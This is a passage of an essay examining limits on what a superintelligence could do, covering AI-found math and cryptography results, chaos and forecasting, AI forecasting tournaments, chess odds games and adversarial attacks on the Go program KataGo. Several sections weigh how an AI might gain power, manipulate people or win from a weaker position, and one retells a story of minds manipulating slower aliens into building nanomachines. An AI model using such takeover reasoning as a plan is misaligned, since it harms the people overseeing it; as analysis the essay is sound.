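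Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" of ETH by OpenAI and Anthropic. The hypothesis is now refuted. OpenAI used Lean to verify its result, according to Xu Yue's (许悦, 2026) Chinese newspaper report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The computer scientist Ryan Williams led the outside examination and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves to help. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the group prepared a clearer one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts a form of "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. That work has moved quickly. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that by late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, with extensive help from ChatGPT.

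Both companies' algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

where O stands for "at most a constant times". The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so it eventually falls below δn for every fixed δ.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods, which counts the switch settings that obey every rule. Counting would be much easier if 100 switches fell into two groups of 50 and no rule mentioned switches from both. One could count the good settings for each group and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split like that, so the method builds a family of related puzzles, controlled by a dial T. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one, and at certain other positions it nearly splits. The counting formula's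 value changes smoothly with T, so the algorithm can calculate it at positions where this takes little computation and use the resulting curve to recover the value at T = 0.

Their small example has three switches. One rule requires switch 1 or switch 2 to be on, and the other requires switch 2 or switch 3. Five of the eight settings obey both. Replacing switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, makes the formula give 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the result is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so going back to T = 0 gives 5, the correct count. In large puzzles, much of the computation goes into working out slopes and higher rates of change.

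The method is useless for actual puzzles. Dias and Lima traced the constants through a second OpenAI proof, which gives a better bound. They found that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the proved running time beats trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could write down a puzzle of that size. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, even after several improvements, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best existing methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Better constants alone would not make it practical, because Majdoddin also found that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's would overtake those methods below about 2^6000 variables, counting only the main part of the running time.

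*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the lower bounds based on ETH still hold, with a very slightly smaller exponent, under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n.

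The experts were wrong about a hypothesis their field had relied on for 27 years, but hard puzzles are still hard. Disproving a supposed limit gives people new abilities only if the improvement is large enough at the problem sizes they actually use.

### A barrier that turned out to be real

Matrix multiplication combines two square grids of numbers into a third, and computers do it constantly, including when they run AI models. For two n-by-n matrices, the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value.

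On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The company had proved in early October that 9/4 was achievable, and outside researchers soon proved the same bound in other ways. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues 2026) uses a different main tool. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's first proof did not.

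The November proof shows that no faster algorithm can exist. If one did, it could be used to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, again ignoring constants, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 divides the work by 10,000^0.12, or about 3. An exponent of 2 would have divided it by a further 10, but the proof rules that out. A threefold saving on such a common operation would be worth a lot of money, but constants are an obstacle here too. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size", meaning no size at which it is known to beat existing methods. Maier doesn't expect the result to change practical computing.

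Unlike ETH, this limit has been proved. It applies to every method that works by arithmetic on the entries, including any that a superintelligence might invent. AI research has removed some barriers that experts had believed in, but it also proved this one, which many had hoped did not exist.

### Cryptography

People also use hard problems as a defense. Cryptography protects messages and accounts by making an intruder solve a problem that should take far too long. The usual ways around a hard problem don't work well here, because designers pick problems they believe are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and a key that is nearly right is normally useless. If the problem is hard enough, even an intruder far more intelligent than the designer can't solve it in time.

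The public-key systems that let strangers communicate securely online rely on the assumption that certain problems are hard enough to compute. A full proof that these systems are secure would also prove that P and NP are different, which no one has done. Cryptographers instead trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it.

In July 2026 this kind of trust proved misplaced for HAWK, a candidate US standard for the digital signatures that let a recipient check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The designers withdrew HAWK the next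 day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack gave no one access to any system.

Halving a key's strength in bits is very different from lowering an exponent from 2 to 1.9992, because it greatly reduces the work at key sizes people actually use. Each bit of strength doubles the work of an attack, so breaking a system with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps. At 64 bits, it takes about 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. The reduction came from a better method, not from more hardware.

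The second case involves the cryptography that protects the internet. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected systems and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official US standards for resisting quantum computers.

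If a weakness like this led to a practical attack and only one party knew of it, that party could gain power, since it might read or forge what everyone else considered secure. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone gained such power. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the US government, and the companies restricted access to the findings. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which also suggests that a secret lead might not last long. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too.

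Defenders can change the problem, in this case by moving to cryptography based on different mathematics. The move takes time, even for organizations that know the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now and have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Moving also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Branwen notes that an intelligence agency can store encrypted data until it can decrypt it, though the two companies have not said whether the new weaknesses would make stored data decryptable.

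## Events that cannot be predicted

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can plan well only if it can foresee the results of its actions. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that could analyze all of it. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to such an intelligence, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past.

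Much of the world isn't as predictable as an eclipse. If everything were, foresight would keep improving with intelligence, and a superintelligence could plan years ahead in detail.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Laplace's intelligence needs perfect measurements. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a measurement that is merely very good supports a forecast only for a limited time. That time is roughly

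t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where t is how long the forecast stays useful, δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The symbol λ stands for the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. An error that starts at δ has grown to about δ·e^(λt) after time t, and the formula gives the moment when it reaches Δ.

Better measurements extend a forecast very little because its length grows only logarithmically with their precision. Each halving of the initial error adds only the time errors take to double. If errors double every day, even a thousandfold better measurement adds only about ten days. An agent can reduce δ with better instruments and avoid adding errors of its own by using a better model, but it can't change λ by thinking harder, because λ is a property of the system.

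In a simplified pinball machine, small prediction errors grow quickly. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimeters and at least 5 centimeters from the others. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it hits a different part of the curved edge and bounces off at a different angle. For a nearly head-on hit, a sideways error d changes the angle by 2d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Over a gap of length L, the error grows to 2Ld/R, which is at least 5d for these dimensions. Glancing hits magnify it more, so the error grows at least fivefold with each collision.

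A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter can therefore predict about three collisions before the error reaches a centimeter. A measurement a million times better, accurate to the width of an atom, adds only about nine more, for a total of about 12. Another millionfold improvement would add about nine more. Soon after that, quantum mechanics would rule out further progress, because it limits how exactly anyone can know both the position and the speed of the ball.

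### The AI Impacts investigation

Heninger and Johnson, who worked for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, used this kind of reasoning to question how much a superintelligence could do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), they consider an agent that has any amount of thinking power but must still obey the laws of physics. They ask how much headroom there is above people, meaning the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible.

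The headroom can be small because people are already nearly perfect, as in tic-tac-toe, or because nobody can do the task well. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos makes many events impossible for anyone to predict well. Their main everyday example is the weather. Atmospheric simulations do well for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year.

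Intelligence can still be useful in chaotic systems, because some patterns are predictable even when individual events aren't. No one can know whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in that month. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding such patterns. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on a starting point that nobody knows exactly.

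Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If tiny uncertainties in the brain grow large enough to affect what people do, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone would react to what it told them. Heninger and Johnson infer that it would have a harder time gaining "precise, long-term control" over a person. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behavior unpredictable, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

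The argument works against a manipulator who has to script a person's behavior months in advance, but ordinary manipulation doesn't require that. Swindlers often succeed without knowing what their victims will say next, because they can watch how a victim responds and adjust. They can also approach many people. If one person in 10,000 falls for a fraudulent email, someone who sends a million will find about 100 victims without needing to know in advance who they will be. Chaos in the brain might still help people, because if an AI has to keep correcting its influence as a person's thoughts drift, the influence should weaken once contact ends.

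### Skill without long-range prediction

Critics of the argument replied that people can become very good at pinball even though nobody can predict the ball's path for more than about a dozen collisions. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it there and aim at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the bumpers as far as they can. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so a player only has to predict the path from one catch to the next. According to these critics, the best players can continue playing this way until they are too tired.

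The limit on prediction restricts a pinball player's score only if scoring depends on long-range prediction. A more intelligent player has no advantage when betting on where the ball will be after 30 collisions, but in a competition for points, the player who can keep the ball in play wins. An agent that only wanted a high number on the display could also open the machine and change the number directly.

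A planner can often make the same choice as the expert player. Nobody can forecast next year's hurricanes, but a government can discourage building on exposed coasts to reduce the damage from whichever storms arrive. More generally, an agent comparing many plans can discard those that depend on a lucky guess. The remaining plans only have to be good enough, so they may be slower or less spectacular than one that relied on perfect foresight.

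Greater intelligence can sometimes also make it possible to steer a system that can't be predicted far ahead. Suppose a magnet under the pinball table can nudge the ball, and a camera measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter after every third collision. Errors grow 125-fold between measurements, to just over a centimeter, and the magnet then nudges the ball back on course. A strong enough magnet could keep the ball on course indefinitely, even though the camera is a million times too coarse to predict a dozen collisions. Engineers use similar fast corrections to control the unstable hot gas in experimental fusion reactors. Some systems can be controlled without any prediction. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

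An agent can therefore use speed and force in place of foresight. But it has to observe and act on the system continuously, and if it loses access, the system becomes unpredictable again. It also has to keep others from interfering, since a weaker opponent who reacts faster may undo each nudge. And it needs the means to steer, such as a magnet for a pinball or a government's authority for people's choice of where to live. The reply thus makes a plan easier to find, but makes the plan depend more on what the agent controls.

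Heninger and Johnson's argument also applies to people, who have built cities and eradicated smallpox despite the same chaos. People did this by finding the parts of the world that are predictable. How much more a superintelligence could do depends on how many of those parts people have missed, and chaos theory gives no general estimate of that.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A forecaster may also fail because nobody has collected the necessary data. This happens even in systems that aren't chaotic.

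Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much intelligent minds can learn from a small amount of data. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received four million bits and realize that they form a picture of another universe. Each new picture takes ten years to arrive, and in between, the world's best minds look for laws that could explain what they have seen. By the fifth picture, they can predict what it will show.

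The alien senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. Over what the aliens experience as three days, people learn their psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and get an unsuspecting alien to mix chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The aliens had reassured one another that anyone can learn only so much from limited data.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is such a limit. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit unrelated to a quantity gives no information about it. But he argues that people are nowhere near the limit. Twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility from a million. In the story's best-known passage, he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

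A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames don't contain the necessary evidence. He agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from them, including that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space and that it speeds up as it falls. But Newton's theory is the much broader claim that all masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other, which looks like evidence against Newton to an observer who doesn't know about the Earth.

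A webcam could not detect the gravitational attraction between two apples. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart would each move only about a billionth of a meter toward the other in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. A camera inside an accelerating spaceship would record the same fall, so the footage could be explained without an enormous unseen planet. Relativity would be even harder to detect, because its predictions differ so little from Newton's at this scale. To test it, astronomers needed an eclipse to check whether the Sun bends passing starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

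To make the point, titotal showed readers pictures of an apple and some grass, and asked how an AI might deduce relativity from them. He then revealed that both were computer-generated. Nobody had programmed general relativity into either scene, so an AI could not have deduced it from the pictures, however long it studied them.

In his reply, titotal takes the passage to mean that the AI would think relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would be considering it, and an ideal reasoner that considers every computable theory would do that before seeing any data. But relativity doesn't help anyone build a device while it is only one of countless candidate theories. On the question that matters for power, titotal is right that more intelligence extracts more from the data, but no more than the data contain.

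A real AI can read about relativity, as titotal acknowledges. The limit applies to facts that nobody has recorded or that someone is hiding. Suppose a computer generated a guard's password from ten random letters and digits. There are about 8 × 10^17 possibilities, and a year of conversation about the guard's childhood would not eliminate any of them. The same conversation might help a great deal if the guard had chosen the password.

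An agent can fill many such gaps by collecting more data. A coin toss is unpredictable to a person watching it, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to call it in midair. In other cases the agent needs a laboratory, a spy or several years of observation. It can plan these investigations better than people would, but it still has to carry them out.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a good place to measure how much room for improvement remains, because the system is chaotic and forecasters have worked on it for generations with some of the world's fastest computers. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They suggest this is because forecasters applied exponentially more computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder with each added day, which is consistent with the horizon formula.

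AI has recently added to this progress. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and in that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting where storms would go. A new method could immediately compete with tools that experts had refined for decades, which suggests that those tools had not reached the limit that chaos sets on forecasting.

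Even a moderate gain in accuracy can give people useful extra warning. Suppose errors in a storm's predicted path double every two days. A model that cut those errors by 30 percent could then predict the path about one day further ahead with the same accuracy.

An extra day of warning is valuable to a city that has to evacuate, and the formula allows this kind of gain. But AI still cannot predict the date of a landfall months ahead, and a much more intelligent successor would face the same exponential growth of errors.

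### Elections, wars and other world events

A planner seeking power most needs to forecast what people and governments will do. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. (They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.) They argued that such events have a high irreducible error, the error that remains however good the forecaster is, and that people are already close to it. They left open how to treat minor human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

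The best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than language models in the most recent comparison. Models are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model it had tested and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

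AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test with questions drawn from data series, such as economic statistics and stock prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often call for judgment about unique events. On data questions, seventeen systems ranked above superforecasters in early results, which the institute publishes once at least 225 of a system's questions have been resolved.

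This comparison has two serious problems. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions AI systems answer now. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that every claim of parity compares improving machines with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

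The other problem concerns the market questions, for which forecasters receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than if they had repeated the price. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A tie between two forecasters who both stay near the market price reveals little about which one understands the world better.

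Tournaments with live human opponents avoid both problems. The forecasting website Metaculus repeatedly matches a team of ten professionals, chosen for their records, against a team of the ten best bots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that the bots are usually general-purpose AI models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

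The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column converts them into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals rated at 50 percent, if every question had been yes-or-no.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 50 percent | Statistically clear human win |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7 percent | Yes |
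| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7 percent | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9 percent | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9 percent | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4 percent | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9 percent | No |

The teams differed very little in the summer. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. As individuals, people still did somewhat better than the bots, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, down from nine in the spring.

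The spring comparison used 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' score from −4.87 to 2.37. Either side could have a modest advantage, but a lead as large as the one people had in 2025 is implausible for either. The questions covered business, technology and sports as well as politics, so the comparison didn't test geopolitical forecasting alone.

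Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people individually. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system came third in the spring. On August 20, before the summer competition ended, a bot led with 661 points to the top human's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the companies involved, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions.

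As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, but only just. AI has matched teams of trained people, and there is no solid evidence that it meaningfully outperforms them. Their explanation is less well supported. If both teams were close to the irreducible error, they should give nearly the same probabilities. But in the spring, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions and the bots won by larger margins on many of the others, so the teams often disagreed. Under this scoring rule, the average of two different forecasts always scores better than the average of their two scores. When the teams are almost tied, averaging their forecasts would probably beat both, which would mean there was still room to improve on the best people.

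The next few seasons should be more informative than the last two, because a system that has just drawn level with people may be about to overtake them or may have reached the limit. If the bots stay level for several years while AI improves at other tasks, that would be good evidence of a low ceiling. If they pull ahead as quickly as they caught up, the prediction will fail.

### The forecasts a planner needs

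Forecasting tournaments test predictions of what will happen, but an agent choosing a plan needs to predict what would happen if it acted. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least as good as top human forecasters at predicting what will happen, but much less proven at predicting the effects of an action. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on such questions.

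A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a planner. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without having caused it. An agent that wanted to influence the economy would need to separate prediction from causation, but it can't rerun the election with a different winner. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study this problem, because they can check the effect of a decision by reloading a saved game and changing it. Success in the game may not carry over to politics.

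Discoveries are especially hard to foresee, since predicting one in detail would mean making it. Alexander says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, but OpenAI published its proof of one, Navier–Stokes, in September. A plan that runs for years has to work despite such surprises, including ones that help the agent's opponents.

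Uncertainty also accumulates over a long plan. If each of ten independent steps has a 90 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a 35 percent chance. An agent that can revise the plan after each step will do better, if a failed step doesn't expose it or use up what it needs for the next attempt.

An AI that forecasts only as accurately as human experts still has a practical advantage. Alexander points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In the spring tournament, the professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. An AI could obtain expert-level forecasts for thousands of possible plans in the time a human team needs for a few, and discard the plans most likely to fail.

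## Contests in which the more intelligent side starts with less

An agent with a good plan may have far less money, equipment and manpower than its opponents. Better thinking can make up for some of this disadvantage. Games are the best place to measure how much, because a stronger player can give up a known number of pieces or minutes and play the same opponent many times.

### A champion without a rook

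In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen started a game against you without one of his rooks, you would probably still lose unless you were a chess master. They see this as one way to understand what it means for Carlsen to be smarter than you at chess. He can win with fewer resources, and the wider the gap in ability, the more pieces he has to give up to make the game roughly even.

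A wide gap should also change how you interpret your opponent's moves. A move that looks bad may well be bad if a slightly better player makes it, but if Carlsen makes it, you have probably missed something. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative efficiency. Alice is "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if he can't predict any way her choices fall short of her goals, and "epistemically efficient" if he can't predict any way her probabilities are wrong. Neither requires Alice to be perfect. Carlsen makes losing moves against the program Stockfish, but an ordinary player can't expect to find better ones without help.

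If a superintelligence were efficient relative to people in every domain that mattered, nobody could base a defense on a mistake they expected it to make. That would be a serious problem for the defenders, but the superintelligence could still lose, because even a player who makes no mistakes can lose from a bad enough position.

### Hoel's no-win scenario

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel builds an argument on that possibility in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people solve. The best human players could at most hope to draw against it in an ordinary game of chess. But if the machine had only its king and pawns, Hoel, who isn't a practiced player, would expect to beat it easily by trading off its pawns.

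Hoel then considers StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He thinks great human players would probably beat a machine consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. The machine might think 100 times faster than they do, but its side of the game wouldn't speed up to match. Hoel argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because predictions get worse and sheer numbers count for more. He compares a lone machine trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player with a single drone on a map that the opponent's bases already cover.

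Hoel is almost certainly right about the king and pawns, but the 30 seconds are a guess, and he gives no results to support it. The larger problem is that a position can be hopeless against correct play, as Zermelo's theorem shows for some games, and still be winnable against a real opponent who makes mistakes. People defending the world against a machine would make mistakes too. Chess programs have played many games from theoretically lost positions, which provide some evidence of how much an opponent's mistakes help the side that starts with less.

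### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score in one game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. A strong grandmaster has a rating of around 2600. The formula also works in reverse: a score against rated opponents can be converted into a performance rating, which puts a handicapped program on the same scale as people.

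Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that volunteers have adapted to play "odds" games, in which it starts with a piece missing. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs and tunes these bots, describes the matches against Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He gives the results against Joel Benjamin and Fabiano Caruana, and those for one-minute games, in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The other results at rook odds come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and Jeffery Xiong's come from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Leela plays quickly whatever the time limit.

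| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Caruana, then world number 2 | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | 14 out of 16 |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Benjamin, a grandmaster | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5 out of 59 |
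| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen | 1 min | Players with very high online ratings at this speed | 363 out of 446 |
| Queen (opponent without a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | Xiong, a top grandmaster | 14 out of 34 |

These handicaps are much larger than most experts thought a program could give to players this good. In Jerusalem, where there was prize money, the Leela Chess Zero project reports that everyone who beat the bot at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, on a scale that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some people lost with over 90 percent. They began with an extra rook but had to avoid serious errors for the whole game while Leela kept complicating the position.

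The time limit made more difference than which piece Leela gave up. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz games against top grandmasters but only 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem, so the extra time was worth nearly 600 points to the humans. Kaufman estimates that in a long game, a fair opponent would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds, a difference of 200. The 600-point gap probably overstates the effect of time, since many of the Jerusalem players were young and improving faster than their ratings. Even so, it suggests that a clever opponent is most dangerous when it can force people to decide quickly.

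The challenge that Xiong won shows how sensitive the results are to time limits. Leela played without its queen and its opponents without a knight, and the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games would win $300. After about 300 games at the original time limits, Leela had scored more than 86 percent against the strongest players. Leela Chess Zero then allowed one more second per move, and Leela's performance rating fell by more than 100 points. Xiong still needed several attempts, and none of the other grandmasters who tried came close. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

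Casual online games probably make the bots look stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who begin to win regularly then stop playing or choose a harder handicap, and that many people match Leela's fast pace when they would do better to slow down. Prize events reduce both problems.

### Playing the opponent as well as the board

Strong chess programs do not automatically play well when they start with fewer pieces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment in which an amateur played Stockfish with various pieces missing. Stockfish couldn't reliably beat him without its queen. Commenters objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't favor traps that a perfect player would avoid. A version of Leela designed to play without its queen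 later did far better, and one commenter wrote that this severely undermined the experiment's main result.

The odds bots learned by playing against programs that imitate people. They avoid even trades, since trailing 8 to 9 in material is better than trailing 4 to 5. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that Leela often has to make its position even worse, for instance by also giving up a couple of pawns, to keep up the tension. So a move that looks like a blunder may be one by the standards of perfect play and still be the best way to beat a human.

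More calculation can make a chess program worse at playing with a material handicap. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with the usual search method, Leela's odds play improved only until it examined about 800 positions per move at queen odds, or 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, it began to play like an ordinary engine, presumably because a deeper search finds the correct reply to each trap and so decides against setting the trap. The paper's new method, which handles the opponent's replies differently, gained about 150 rating points against people online.

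The results from chess odds games support both sides of the argument. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that before the specialized networks, the best program at knight odds had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its matches against grandmasters. Within months the specialized networks did better, at least in fast games, which showed that the earlier record was not the limit of what skill can overcome. But the improvement depended on practice against realistic imitations of human players, which can be built from millions of recorded human games. An agent planning something nobody has ever tried would have much less to practice on.

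### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spot

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a weaker player can receive a handicap of several extra stones at the start. There is less evidence about handicaps in Go than in chess. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* estimates that KataGo, the strongest public Go program, could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. KataGo's main developer added that in some training games, one copy of the program searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both copies are given this information. The stronger copy therefore learns to choose positions in which the weaker one is likely to make mistakes.

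Yet KataGo, which is far better than any professional, had a weakness that an amateur can understand. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it. The second program could play a fixed copy of KataGo any number of times and see how KataGo would respond to any position, but it couldn't look inside the network. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

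The first version of the attack got KataGo to end the game early, while KataGo was behind on points, but it worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. After the researchers blocked that method, the attacker found a better one. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

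Most amateur Go players can beat the attacker, although it beats a program that beats every professional. Human experts have also learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer's help to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

This is a counterexample to the idea that a large enough gap in skill guarantees relative efficiency. KataGo was far better than people in almost every position, but once people knew the trick, they could predict exactly how it would fail. A superintelligence could have similar blind spots, and high average performance wouldn't rule them out.

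Repairing the weakness turned out to be hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after some retraining the attacker won 92 percent of games again. The retraining took 8 percent of the computation spent on the defense.
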